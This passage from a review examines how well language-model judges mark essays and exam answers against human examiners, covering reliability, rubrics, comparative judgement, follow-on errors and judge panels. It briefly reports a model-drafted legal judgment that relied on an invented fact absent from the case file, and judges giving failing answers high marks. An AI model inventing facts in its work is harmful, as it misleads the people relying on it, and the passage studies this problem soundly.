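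Neighbouring levels in a rubric may differ by a single adjective, such as "good", "excellent" or "outstanding". Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, suggest that experienced markers develop their own sense of these words, while a language model cannot reliably match them to features of an essay. Human examiners can also compare an essay with exemplar scripts, which are more concrete than adjectives.

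### The Durham essays

Yeadon and colleagues tested whether exemplars do the same for a judge. They had 60 scripts from a physics module at Durham University, each with five essays of about 300 words on subjects such as the debate between the philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Karl Popper. Students wrote some scripts and language models wrote others. Five people with experience of the module marked every script out of 100 without knowing who had written it. Five scripts then became exemplars, leaving 55 for the test.

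The five models that had marked the short physics questions also marked the essays under three conditions: with no guidance, with the human markers' scheme, and with that scheme plus the exemplars and their marks. The scheme set out course content and ideas that an essay might include, so it was closer to a list of possible points than to a set of levels.

The averages and standard deviations in the table pool the marks of all five judges. The errors and correlations compare the judges' average mark for each script with the human average. The figures for the human markers compare pairs of markers.

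| Marks from | Average | Standard deviation | Average error | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human markers | 66.3 | 6.1 | 6.8 | 0.05 |
| Judges, no guidance | 52.4 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 0.09 |
| Judges, scheme | 53.6 | 9.8 | 12.9 | −0.04 |
| Judges, scheme and exemplars | 64.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 0.03 |

The judges marked about 14 points too low without the scheme and 13 points too low with it. The prompts probably contributed to this, because they contained an instruction to be strict and no information about the usual marks. The scheme's effect varied by judge, reducing GPT-5.2's error from 11.0 to 8.7 but raising Grok 4.1's from 9.6 to 14.5.

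With exemplars, the judges' average mark came close to the human average and their error fell by three-quarters, but they still didn't rank the scripts as the human markers did. They could have achieved that error without reading the essays. The exemplars came from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the human averages, and their marks ran from 12.2 to 14.2 out of 20. If the human averages were roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation was about 3 marks out of 100, and a marker who gave every script 66 would have been about 2.4 marks off on average, less than the judges were. Yeadon and colleagues likewise conclude that the judges learned from the exemplars where marks usually fall but didn't get better at telling the essays apart.

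### Why the human marks can't settle the question

These results don't show that the judges were wrong about the essays, because two human markers agreed little more than they would have by chance. Their marks differed by 6.8 on average, compared with an expected 6.9 if each had drawn marks at random from the same normal distribution with a standard deviation of 6.1.

Averaging five markers helps only a little. A single marker's ICC was 0.035, so the standard formula gives the average of five a reliability of about 0.15. Even a noise-free judge's expected correlation with that average would be only √0.15, or 0.39. For a decent judge, whose marks correlated at 0.6 with a very large panel's, it would be about 0.23. The 95% intervals for the judges' correlations run from −0.17 to 0.34 without guidance and from −0.22 to 0.28 with exemplars. Both include 0.23 and zero, so the data can't distinguish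 a decent judge from a useless one.

One judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, ranked the scripts similarly each time it marked them with the scheme, with a correlation of about 0.85 between runs. It was evidently responding to something in the essays, which could have been quality that the human markers didn't agree on or something irrelevant.

The experiment was also a weak test of exemplars, because the judges had five examples of nearly the same standard. The highest and lowest had scores 10 marks apart, but with a reliability of 0.15, a new panel of five markers would be expected to place them only about 1.5 marks apart. An exam board's standardising scripts usually cover every level, so they might help a judge much more.

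Kay and colleagues tried other ways of giving a judge some of an examiner's experience. They used 50 first-year bioscience essays from a UK university, each marked by one academic on seven criteria, and had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant apply the same rubric. In one version, the models marked the essays one after another in the same chat, so that they could compare each essay with the earlier ones, as examiners do. Seeing the earlier essays evidently wasn't enough to make the models use them as an examiner would, since their average marks rose to about 7 points above the human average and the spread narrowed more than in any other version. Giving the models human marks, with or without written feedback, improved the results only modestly and inconsistently.

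### Marks that bunch in the middle

OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment*, a project hosted by the University of Cambridge, was a larger study. In it, 125 psychology students at three universities volunteered 761 coursework and examination essays that already had moderated marks. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 marked them again. The table compares a weighted average of the three models' marks with the official mark. The degree bands are the British classes, from first to fail.

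| University | Essays | Same degree band | Average gap in marks | QWK | Spearman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The same judges did far better at Cambridge than at Manchester Metropolitan. Agreement on the band also depends on how many essays lie near a boundary, which may be why Cambridge and Nottingham differ by ten percentage points despite the same average gap. Without a second set of human marks, it is unclear how well two examiners would have agreed at each university.

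The researchers compared 27 prompts for each model, some with a full rubric and some with none, and used a fifth of the essays to choose the best. Those essays stayed in the final results, which probably makes the figures slightly too favourable. Because the report covers only the best prompts, it doesn't show how much the rubric helped.

The judges agreed with each other (ICC 0.91) much more than with the examiners. They tended to give slightly higher marks to essays with a wider range of words, longer sentences or more text, while these features had almost no relationship with the examiners' marks. Some of the judges' agreement may therefore come from shared preferences that the examiners didn't have.

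All three judges also gave the best essays lower marks than the examiners did and the worst essays higher marks. Kay and colleagues found the same pattern. They estimated that a model would give about 16 marks more than the human marker to an essay the human gave 50, and about 13 fewer to one the human gave 80.

Some of this bunching would happen even with a perfect judge. An essay that one examiner gives 80 has often benefited from a generous error, so anyone else who marks it will tend to give it less. But this doesn't explain all of it. If the examiners' reliability is r, √r is both the highest correlation with their marks that an independent marker can expect and the ratio of a noise-free marker's spread to theirs. At Cambridge the judges' correlation reached 0.65, so a noise-free marker should have had at least 0.65 times the examiners' spread, but Gemini 3 Flash had only 0.47 times.

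### Estonia's school-leaving essays

*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) used official criteria and had two human marks for every essay. The essays came from national trial examinations in 2024, with 781 from the ninth grade and 764 from the twelfth. The official rubric has nine categories, each worth 0 to 3 points. Some depend on counting mistakes, while others depend on whether a title is "captivating" or the arguments are "clear". The judges marked each category in a separate call. The table compares their totals, out of 27, with the average of the two human markers.

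| Grade | Judge | Bias | Average error | Within the human range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | GPT-4o | +0.46 | 2.66 | 67% |
| 9 | o4-mini | 0.00 | 2.68 | 68% |
| 9 | GPT-4.1 | +1.71 | 2.94 | 64% |
| 9 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.11 | 2.95 | 61% |
| 9 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | −3.66 | 4.24 | 46% |
| 12 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.73 | 3.35 | 55% |
| 12 | GPT-4.1 | +4.68 | 4.97 | 36% |
| 12 | GPT-4.1, told not to be lenient | +4.27 | 4.69 | 39% |

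Karjus and colleagues conclude that the judges can perform comparably to human markers. The ninth-grade results support this better than the twelfth-grade ones, and the last column favors the judges because of how the human range was calculated. They added up the lower mark in every category to get the bottom of the range, and the higher mark to get the top. If one examiner gives 3 and 1 in two categories and the other gives 1 and 3, the range runs from 2 to 6, even though both totals are 4.

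Relative to human markers, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both graded twelfth-grade essays about 3 points more generously than ninth-grade essays. The two rubrics are similar, but examiners expect more from older students, and a word like "clear", which appears in both rubrics, doesn't specify how much more. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be lenient hardly helped. An evaluator who corrects a judge's bias on one exam can't assume that the same correction will work on another.

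Estonian examiners disagree too. In the real twelfth-grade exam, two experts mark each essay, and a third marks it if their scores differ by more than 30%. In 2024, 8.5% of essays needed a third marker. Of the 96 students who appealed that year, 60% had their marks raised.

### Why GCSE English looks better

On GCSE English, the best judge agreed with the examiners better (QWK 0.75) than the examiners agreed with each other (0.65). The range of quality in the scripts may account for much of the contrast with Durham. The GCSE answers came from the full range of attainment. At Durham, the part of the marks that markers had in common had a standard deviation of only about 1, while the noise in each marker's marks had a standard deviation of about 6. If the Durham scripts had varied enough to raise the common part's standard deviation to 8, the correlation between two equally noisy markers would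 have been 64/(64 + 36), or 0.64, almost the same as the GCSE examiners' agreement.

The tasks also differ. In the GCSE writing task, 16 of the 40 marks are for technical accuracy, and a marker can see spelling and punctuation errors on the page. The Durham prompts covered accuracy, relevance and the quality of the argument. The GCSE result is also based on only eight questions. Agreement varied considerably between OPRAISE's three universities within one subject, so a different eight questions might have given a noticeably different figure.

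Essays by current models are probably more like the Durham scripts, because they tend to be similar to each other in quality. In Lin's study, the scores for the six versions' essays differed by no more than 4% of full marks, whatever guidance the judges had. No examiner marked these essays, so it is unclear whether they were equally good or the judges missed the differences.

A judge can also give nearly all of a model's essays full marks. Karjus and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the rubric rewritten as advice, had it write 20 twelfth-grade essays, and then had it mark them using the stricter prompt. Nineteen got 27 out of 27, and the average was 26.95. The same judge gave students an average of 18.2. Again, no examiner marked the model's essays. An evaluator couldn't use scores this close to the maximum to compare two strong models.

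### Comparing essays instead of marking them

Someone who can't say what an essay is worth may still be able to say which of two essays is better. This is the idea behind comparative judgement, which goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in the 1920s. Markers see two scripts at a time and choose the better one. A statistical model then turns many such choices into a scale. In the commonly used Bradley–Terry model, script i has a quality θᵢ, and the probability that it beats script j is

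P(i beats j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

A program finds the values of θ that best fit the choices. A script whose θ is 1 higher than another's should win 73% of the time.

No More Marking, which sells comparative judgement to schools, has used the method on about 3 million pieces of writing and has offered AI judges since 2025. The company says comparative judgement is more accurate than marking with a scheme, though it has a commercial interest in the claim.

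In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared rubric scoring with pairwise comparison. They had Claude Opus 4.6 produce intermediate, good and excellent work for 30 legal tasks, so they knew the intended order. For each task, a practising lawyer either scored one document at each level with an expert-written rubric or compared the three in pairs. The 51 lawyers' comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, and their rubric scores had one of 0.150. The lawyers typically took 1.9 minutes to make a comparison and 4.7 minutes to give a rubric score.

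Comparison and rubric scoring differed much less on individual judgements. The document that was meant to be better won 66.9% of the comparisons and came out ahead in 54.2% of the pairs scored by rubric, with ties counted as half. Combining the judgements made this modest advantage very large, because each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels. A majority of 17 judgements will be right about 93% of the time if each judgement is right 67% of the time, but only about 64% of the time if each is right 54% of the time.

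Length may explain much of the advantage that remains. In 99.3% of the comparisons, the document meant to be better was also longer. Yang and colleagues had Claude rewrite the weaker documents to be longer than the excellent ones, and 12 of the lawyers repeated 300 comparisons. Their preference for the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The midpoint, 57%, is a rough estimate for documents of equal length, only slightly above the rubric's 54.2%. This estimate may be too low, since the longer versions could also have been better. Length may also have raised the rubric scores.

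Language models also did better when comparing documents in pairs. GPT-5.4's rankings correlated with the lawyers' rankings at 0.375 when it compared documents and 0.200 when it used the rubric, and all eight models tested recovered the intended order more often by comparing documents. The advantage is less clear on real exam scripts. Nagl reports that in the US law finals, comparing scripts in pairs with the professor's rubric did no better than marking them one at a time with the same rubric.

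Nagl's main objection is that a ranking gives no reasons tied to criteria and no grade that stays the same when the other candidates change. The best of twenty weak essays still comes first. Yang and colleagues also accept that rubrics can show why one document is better, which a simple preference can't. A ranking may be enough for a leaderboard of models, but an evaluator who wants to say that a model would pass an examination also needs the examination's standard.

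No More Marking met the same problem with mock GCSEs, because its method automatically gave the best pupil in a group 40 out of 40. Its newer system, Double Marker, brings back the marking scheme. AI judges first compare scripts within each school, then compare a fifth of the scripts across schools to put all pupils on one scale. Teachers mark a sample with the official scheme, typically six or seven scripts each, without seeing the AI marks, and a program adjusts the scale to fit the teachers' marks. The company tried this in 14 schools and considers it a success, but it hasn't published figures for how closely the final marks match those given by examiners.

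An evaluator could set the scale for models' essays in a similar way, by including the board's standardising scripts in the comparisons. An essay that is usually judged better than the script given 17 marks and worse than the one given 22 should get a mark between the two. According to Nagl, nobody has yet tested a judge that makes such comparisons and also gives a reason for each criterion.

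## Valid answers and serious errors the scheme does not foresee

Points-based schemes are more precise than essay descriptors, but only for the answers their writers anticipated. AQA reduces this problem by amending each scheme after examiners have read students' scripts, but a language model may solve a problem by a method no student tried, or write a polished legal judgment containing a mistake that would fail a human candidate. An examiner can refer such an answer to a senior colleague, but an automatic grader needs a rule, which most schemes don't provide.

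### Different methods and missing steps

Huang had to make several such rules when marking solutions to the theory paper of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad. The solutions came from an agent, a program that has Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview attempt each sub-question several times or check its measurements, then write a final version. Huang ran the agent five times on each of the three problems and gave every solution full marks. Any deduction would have broken the perfect score, so the result depends on how Huang treated solutions that departed from the scheme.

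Huang forgave missing minor steps in solutions that followed the official method, but not gaps in solutions that used very different methods. This is reasonable, because a marker can see from the official solution what belongs in a gap but has no such guide to an unfamiliar method. Huang admits that the rule about minor steps is a bit subjective, but expects that most physics professors would accept all the solutions, though no second marker checked this.

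The scheme for the 0.9-point question about orbital speeds reserves 0.2 points for limits that candidates weren't asked to find. Huang did not deduct points from solutions that left the limits out. Under the published scheme, a solution with neither limit would lose the 0.2 points, and the total would be 29.8 out of 30.

Huang's total is a better measure of whether the agent did what the question asked. The stricter total is better for comparing the agent with human contestants, whose markers presumably followed the published scheme. An evaluator could label the criteria that go beyond the question and report the score with and without them.

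Another option is to ignore the official list of steps and mark the answer's own derivation. *PHYSELITE* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark of 11,586 problems from Chinese students' olympiad training, which have worked solutions but no mark values. Three models judge each answer separately. Each divides the answer into its main steps and gives each step 1, 0.5 or 0. The average over the steps is the "process score", and the benchmark uses the mean of the three models' scores.

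Human experts marked 800 of the answers for comparison. The judges' average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.06 in mechanics to 0.13 in optics. This is encouraging, but Xu and colleagues don't report the error separately for answers that used a different method from the worked solution. The judges could have been much less accurate on those answers, which are the main reason to mark this way.

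The process score also depends on how the judge divides the answer into steps. An answer with three correct steps and one wrong one scores 0.75, but it scores 0.86 if the judge splits the correct part into six smaller steps. A derivation that stops halfway could score highly unless the judge counts the missing part as a step. An official scheme avoids both problems by fixing the steps and their marks in advance.

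A grader who marks the answer's own derivation must still decide how much explanation each step needs. In one problem, two identical balls at temperatures T₀ and 2T₀ exchange heat until both reach 3T₀/2. The tested model used the standard formula for each ball's entropy change and got the correct total, mc ln(9/8). GPT-5.2 gave the step 0.5 because the answer didn't explain the reversible path behind the formula. The human expert gave it 1 because the formula already follows from that path.

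The expert's view seems right here, but it wouldn't suit every question. In the German olympiad problem about the Doppler effect, the marks were for the derivation. The rubric should therefore state, for each question, which results a candidate may use without deriving them.

The simplest remedy is to include several official solutions in the rubric, as HiPhO does, but this covers only the methods that the organisers thought of. Giving full marks for a correct final answer covers every valid method, but it also gives full marks to faulty reasoning that reaches the correct answer.

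### Follow-on errors in physics

The agent's discarded attempts include a good test of whether a judge can handle follow-on errors. One sub-question asks for the force on a mass after a small displacement. The correct force pushes the mass further away, but in 5 of 20 attempts Gemini added a minus sign, so that the force pulled the mass back. The next sub-question starts from this result, and in 5 of 20 attempts at it, Gemini had the correct force available but added a minus sign while copying it. The agent corrected all these errors before producing its final solutions.

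A candidate who gets the sign of the force wrong in the first sub-question and then uses that force consistently has made one mistake, and an examiner who allows for follow-on errors would deduct marks only once. A candidate who finds the right force but miscopies its sign has made a new mistake in the second sub-question. If a third candidate makes both mistakes, they cancel, and the candidate ends up using the right force. A judge given only the second sub-question can't tell the first two candidates apart, and would probably give the third full marks.

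Even a judge that sees the whole answer needs a rule for inherited errors. Xu and colleagues print two answers with such errors, both marked by GPT-5.2. In the first, Claude Opus 4.6 misread the spacing between peaks on a graph as 10 THz instead of about 2.35 THz. It then calculated a film's thickness correctly from the wrong spacing, and the judge gave that step 0.5. In the second, Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote 27 instead of 21 in an expression for the heat absorbed by a gas. It then integrated that expression correctly, but the judge gave the integration 0.

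With full credit for correct work on the wrong values, the answers would have scored 0.8 and 0.7 instead of 0.7 and 0.5. Xu and colleagues don't mention inherited errors in their definitions of the three step scores, which may explain why the judge was inconsistent. A rule for such errors would be easy to add, and it could have a limit like AQA's, which gave credit for "1000 – their 225" only if the candidate's product was below 1,000. Qwen's wrong expression put the change from absorbing heat to releasing it outside the range of volumes in the question, which might have alerted a careful candidate to the error.

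### Steps that never arise

In law, an early decision can remove a later question. Nagl gives an example in which question A, worth four marks, decides whether question B, worth six, arises. A candidate who rejects A on good grounds has no reason to discuss B. Under German examination law, the examiner may not mark a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong, even if the official solution accepts A. The table shows three imaginary candidates who all argue A well.

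| Answer | A | B | Total out of 10 | Rescaled to the marks available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts A and discusses B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Rejects A and stops | 4 | – | 4 | 10 |
| Rejects A but also discusses B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

If the total is out of ten, the candidate who stops gets half as many marks as the one who accepts A, despite making no mistake. Rescaling the four marks to ten instead gives this candidate a perfect score for less work. Nagl concludes that the examiner has to decide how candidates on the shorter path can earn comparable marks. For example, if rejecting A raises a different question, that question could carry the other six marks.

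German exams sometimes solve the problem by asking for an auxiliary opinion, in which the candidate also discusses B in case their decision on A is wrong. An evaluator could add this instruction to the question for every tested model. The question would then differ slightly from the one human candidates answered, but all ten marks would be available however the model decided A.

If the candidate rejects A wrongly, the missing discussion of B is a follow-on error, and the examiner decides how many marks to deduct for the wrong decision. The judge therefore has to record why B is missing, and can't do so with a rubric that allows only "met" and "not met", because a step that didn't arise gets the same mark as one the candidate forgot. Nagl also warns against letting the judge choose the higher-scoring path when an answer contradicts itself, because that would reward a model for arguing both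 ways.

When a dispute affects only the result, it is enough to make the criterion outcome-neutral, so that the argument earns credit whichever conclusion it reaches. Instead of "concludes that the contract is void", the criterion could require the candidate to state the condition for a valid contract, apply it to the facts and draw a conclusion that follows.

Nagl found no study that had tested an automatic grader of legal answers on alternative solutions or follow-on errors, so both remedies remain proposals. *BenGER* provides some evidence that the problem is real. It had one reference solution for each case, and its automatic judge differed from human graders most on presentation and on results that candidates had reached by another line of reasoning.

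### Errors that should fail an answer

A scheme can also be too generous. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) reports the Polish study in which an LLM judge gave high marks to failing answers. The study used the exam that selects members of the National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates have two hours to draft a judgment. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik took the exam after the human candidates, with software that searched legislation and earlier rulings. The official examining committee marked the models' judgments by its usual standards.

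GPT-4o marked the same judgments, using eight criteria that the researchers had taken from the committee's documents.

| Criterion | Maximum points |
| --- | --- |
| Use of existing, necessary and applicable law | 30 |
| Analysis of the facts | 30 |
| Construction of the judgment | 20 |
| Formulation of the ruling | 10 |
| Legal language | 5 |
| Vocabulary | 2 |
| Clarity and conciseness | 2 |
| General style | 1 |

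GPT-4o gave the three judgments marks of 85 to 90, while the committee gave them 8 to 37. According to Nagl, the committee failed all three for "cardinal" errors, which are serious enough to fail an answer by themselves.

Adding up the points for each criterion can't reliably produce that kind of failure. A judgment that applied entirely the wrong law could still get 70 points, and one that also got no points for the facts could get 40. The models' judgments probably looked professional, since Karp and colleagues had written sentences in advance that their software assembled into the procedural part of each one. All three committee marks were below 40, so the committee may have let the serious errors affect the marks for the other criteria too.

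One remedy is to define the fatal errors in advance, have the judge check for each one separately, and have a program cap the total below the pass mark if the judge finds any. This would work only if the judge recognised the errors, and GPT-4o apparently missed them or treated them as minor. Criteria other than law and facts carry only 40 points, so it must have given each judgment at least 45 of the 60 points for law and facts. Newer models might do better, especially if asked about one specific error at a time. A program could also check for some errors without a model, such as citations of provisions that don't exist.

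A cap also increases the harm done by false alarms. If a judge wrongly found a fatal error in 5% of good answers and each one fell from 80 points to 40, the average would drop by two points. Human examiners also disagree about which errors are fatal, so Nagl argues that each marking scheme should specify them before marking begins. No study has tested whether such a rule would have caught the errors in the Polish judgments.

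### When examiners disagree about the standard

Qualified examiners sometimes fill a gap in the scheme in opposite ways. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, three examiners and 26 judge models marked the same 15 answers, five to each of three questions. As is normal for the Thai bar exam, the examiners did not meet beforehand to agree on a standard.

The examiners disagreed sharply about three answers to a question on company law. Each answer reached the correct conclusion without citing Section 1023/1, the exception for people who act in good faith. This section is decisive in the official answer, but the marking regulation has no rule for answers that reach the correct conclusion without it. Examiner A treated the reasoning as unusable, while B and C considered it good. The table shows the examiners' marks out of 10 and those of the three judges examined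 most closely in the study.

| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

All three judges mentioned the missing section in their reasons for every one of these marks, but they gave it less weight than Examiner A did. Without these three answers, the examiners' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rises from 0.36 to 0.73, close to the three judges' 0.79.

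Of the 26 judges, 22 gave the three answers an average of at least 5, in or near Examiner B and C's range of 6 to 8. Sixteen were within that range, four were slightly below it and two were above it. Another three averaged between 4.5 and 4.9. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to Examiner A, averaging 2.33, but it gave one of the answers 5.5, so none of the judges consistently marked as A did.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of the judges whose average fell between the two groups, but only because it gave some of the 15 answers 3.5 and the rest 7.5. GPT-5.4 Mini gave the three answers 7.5 or 8. In its reasons, it typically noted that an answer's reasoning was wrong or incomplete, then gave a high mark because the conclusion was correct. The regulation requires the examiner to consider both the reasoning and the conclusion.

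These three answers are a small basis for a general claim about judges. They all omit the same section, so the result reflects one disagreement between one examiner and two others. But it shows a risk in choosing the judge that agrees best with a panel's average mark, since that method favours the majority's reading wherever the panel is split. Averaging the examiners' marks doesn't resolve the dispute either, because it would give the second answer 5, which none of them thought it deserved.

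The examining body could resolve this by ruling on the most that an answer without Section 1023/1 can earn, and the evaluator could then add that limit to the rubric. The study didn't test such a limit, but the three judges in the table had already noticed the omission and could probably have applied either ruling. Without a ruling, the evaluator can report the score under both readings. A difference of six points is large on a three-question, 30-point paper with a usual pass mark of 15.

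### Standards that examiners don't write down

Examiners also apply standards that they rarely think to write down. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* divides examiners' judgement into three levels. The first is codified practice, such as the official glossary for the New South Wales exams, where "explain" requires a link between cause and effect. The second is experience of marking, including knowledge of common misconceptions and a sense of how much evidence is enough. The third is moderation, in which examiners adjust their standards together after seeing how a whole year group performed.

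A rubric can include the first level fairly easily. The researchers' system generates criteria for each question from the syllabus, the glossary, performance descriptions and thirteen official marking principles, one of which allows for alternative correct approaches. On a five-mark economics question about other countries' trade barriers, an answer that says the barriers worsen Australia's current account without explaining how would get two or three marks. The system covers the second level only partly and leaves moderation to people.

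The system's marks were nevertheless further from a human tutor's than those GPT-5 gave without it. In a test on 37 questions, GPT-5 received only the syllabus, the glossary verbs and five marked examples, and its marks had a weighted kappa of 0.64 with the tutor's. The examples may have conveyed some of the tutor's unwritten standards. But there was only one tutor, who made some mistakes under time pressure, so closer agreement didn't always mean better marking.

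The system did better on explaining its marks. Two judge models rated its explanations above the tutor's for 26 questions and favoured neither overall for the other 11. The judges' criteria came from the state's marking principles, which the system also follows, so the comparison favoured the system.

A marking scheme may give little or no credit for some qualities that examiners value. In the Polish criteria, concision and clarity together earn at most two points out of 100. Time limits already discourage human candidates from writing long answers, so a scheme written for them has little need to reward short ones. Calibration, or expressing the right degree of confidence, may also go unrewarded. If a criterion requires only the correct conclusion, a candidate who guesses it and states it as certain gets the same mark as one who explains which assumption it depends on.

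Unsupported additions are more serious. When a case description indicated that an appeal had failed a formal requirement, Karp and colleagues' software wrote that the appellant had been asked to correct the problem and had done so in time. The software omitted this claim only if the description clearly stated that nobody had corrected the problem. A judgment could therefore rely on an event that wasn't in the case file. None of the eight criteria specifically penalises invented facts, though an examiner could deduct marks for them under the analysis of the facts.

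AQA's "right + wrong = wrong" rule applies to false additions only where a question requires a set number of responses, not in a long essay. A scheme that deducts points for errors on listed criteria, as in the cancer-care study, would also miss a made-up claim on a subject that no criterion covers. To catch such claims, the evaluator can have a judge check each factual claim in the answer against the question's materials and report how many are unsupported. Keeping this count separate from the exam mark keeps the mark comparable with those of human candidates, whose answers weren't checked this way.

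Nagl suggests reserving a limited share of the marks, perhaps a tenth, for sound but unexpected work. The marker could award these for an unforeseen solution or for giving the most important issues the most attention, but would have to give a written reason. This resembles the discretion examiners already have, and it is also untested.

### Sending answers to an examiner

No rubric will cover every case, so some answers need a human decision, and it is difficult to choose which ones. Sending only borderline answers to an examiner wouldn't have helped in the Polish study, because 85 to 90 points was probably far from the pass mark. Nagl therefore wants the judge to refer any answer that takes an unforeseen path, contradicts itself or includes something a criterion can't be applied to, however confident the judge is about the mark.

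Referral has had more testing than the other remedies. Nagl cites a physics exam in which setting aside uncertain cases raised agreement with human markers on the rest. In a calculus exam, people had to mark about 70% of the items before the results were as accurate as human marking, which would save little work. It is also unknown how often examiners would correct a confident but wrong mark, and people tend to move towards a mark they have already seen. The examiner should therefore mark the answer before looking at the judge's mark.

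Evaluators could reduce the work by asking examiners to rule on types of answer instead of marking each answer. Models often produce similar solutions. For example, o1-preview made the same omission in all 20 attempts at the helicopter problem. An examiner could rule once on such an omission or on a new method. The evaluator would then add the ruling to the rubric and have the judge re-mark every answer to that question.

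Before relying on any of these remedies, an evaluator can test the judge on altered versions of one good answer, as Nagl proposes. An examiner decides beforehand how each change should affect the mark. A version that substitutes a valid alternative argument should keep the credit, and one that omits a decisive reason should lose it. If the change is an early mistake that the rest of the answer follows consistently, the mark should fall only by the amount the examiner has set. A further mistake in a later step should lower the mark further. The same method would work for a fatal error, which should bring the answer below the pass mark however well the rest reads.

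## Repeatability, bias and manipulation of the judge

Three possible problems with judges need separate tests. A judge that marks an altered answer correctly once may mark it differently on the next run. A second judge may disagree with the first, and an irrelevant feature, such as an answer's length, may influence both.

### Marking the same answer again

In Lin's experiment, each judge marked every answer three times, and 73% of the repeat markings were identical. The standard deviation between one judge's marks for the same answer was 0.050 of full marks, or one mark on a 20-mark question. More reasoning made the judges more consistent. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the standard deviation fell from 0.080 at low reasoning effort to 0.038 at high effort. These answers were fairly easy to mark consistently, because most were good and a quarter of the questions had only two possible marks.

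In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Schaus and Ronval (2026) had Gemini 3.8 Flash mark 435 handwritten geometry scripts four times. The scripts came from the 2026 civil engineering entrance examination at UCLouvain, a Belgian university. The rubric restated the instructors' scheme as 28 yes-or-no criteria, and a program added up the marks. Two runs gave the same total for a script 67.5% of the time, and the average difference was 0.58 marks out of 40.

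The judge made the same decision in all four runs on 97.1% of criteria, but only 49% of scripts got the same total every time, because small instabilities add up over 28 criteria. If decisions on different criteria varied independently, about 44% of scripts (0.971²⁸) would keep the same total. Decisions were least stable on whether a written proof was sufficient. The result changed between pass and fail for 23 scripts (5.3%).

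Averaging the marks from the four runs barely brought them closer to the examiners' marks. The average gap was 1.87 marks, compared with 1.88 to 2.01 for single runs, so most of the disagreement recurred in every run. Some of it came from the examiners, who had occasionally clicked the wrong box and given full marks to a blank answer.

Older judges were less consistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored answers to 29 questions 50 times, and 44.7% of the variance in scores came from the judges' own noise. Competing answers often differed by only 0.19 to 0.36 points on average, so even modest noise could hide the difference.

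Part of this noise comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that temperature caused between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeat markings, depending on the judge. Setting it to zero made marks more repeatable but hardly changed how harsh each judge was.

### Replacing one judge with another

Lin also calculated how much of the variation in marks came from the answers and how much from the judges. *LLM Judges as Raters* did the same for 977 practice essays by Brazilian students and found very different results. In that study, 12 judges marked the essays on the five official criteria of ENEM, the national school-leaving examination.

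| Source of variation | Lin's Taiwanese questions | ENEM essays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Differences between answers, including between questions | 95.6% | 60.2% |
| Some judges being harsher overall | 0.2% | 16.7% |
| Judges differing over particular answers or questions | 4.3% | 15.3% |
| Noise between repeat markings | mostly averaged out | 7.8% |

On the Taiwanese questions, the choice of judge made little difference. The larger models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave much the same marks as the cheaper judges. But the 95.6% covers 24 questions, so it partly reflects differences in their difficulty. The judges' share would probably be larger in a comparison of several models' answers to one question.

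On the ENEM essays, the marks depended heavily on the choice of judge. Llama 3.3 70B's marks averaged 30 points above the human marks on the 1,000-point scale, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged 189 below. Yet all 12 judges had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays would have passed under the human marks but failed under those of Amazon's Nova Lite.

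The essays had no official answer to give the judges a common standard, and the judges were 12 different models, whereas Lin's experiment used versions of only two. Lin's set included few essays, and their marks were so similar that they were a weak test. The 0.2% is therefore good evidence about questions with an official answer but poor evidence about essays.

Lin concludes that one judge is enough, because average reliability was 0.923 for panels of two judges and 0.922 for panels of six. But these ICC figures describe a single judge's mark, so adding judges should make the reliability estimate more precise but not raise it. By the standard formula for averages, the mean of two judges' marks would have a reliability of about 0.96, and the mean of six about 0.99. One judge may still be enough for many purposes, since 0.92 is high. A second judge protects against an unlucky choice, although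 even the least reliable pair reached 0.869.

### Why agreement doesn't show that judges are right

The formula for averages treats everything the judges share as correct. If they share mistakes, a larger panel only makes those mistakes look more certain. For k equally accurate judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

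*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five. In up to 28% of the study's comparisons, the difference between two systems was significant only if the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were worth about two independent ones. The best judge alone did better than the panel's majority vote, because the weaker judges made the same mistakes as each other and outvoted it.

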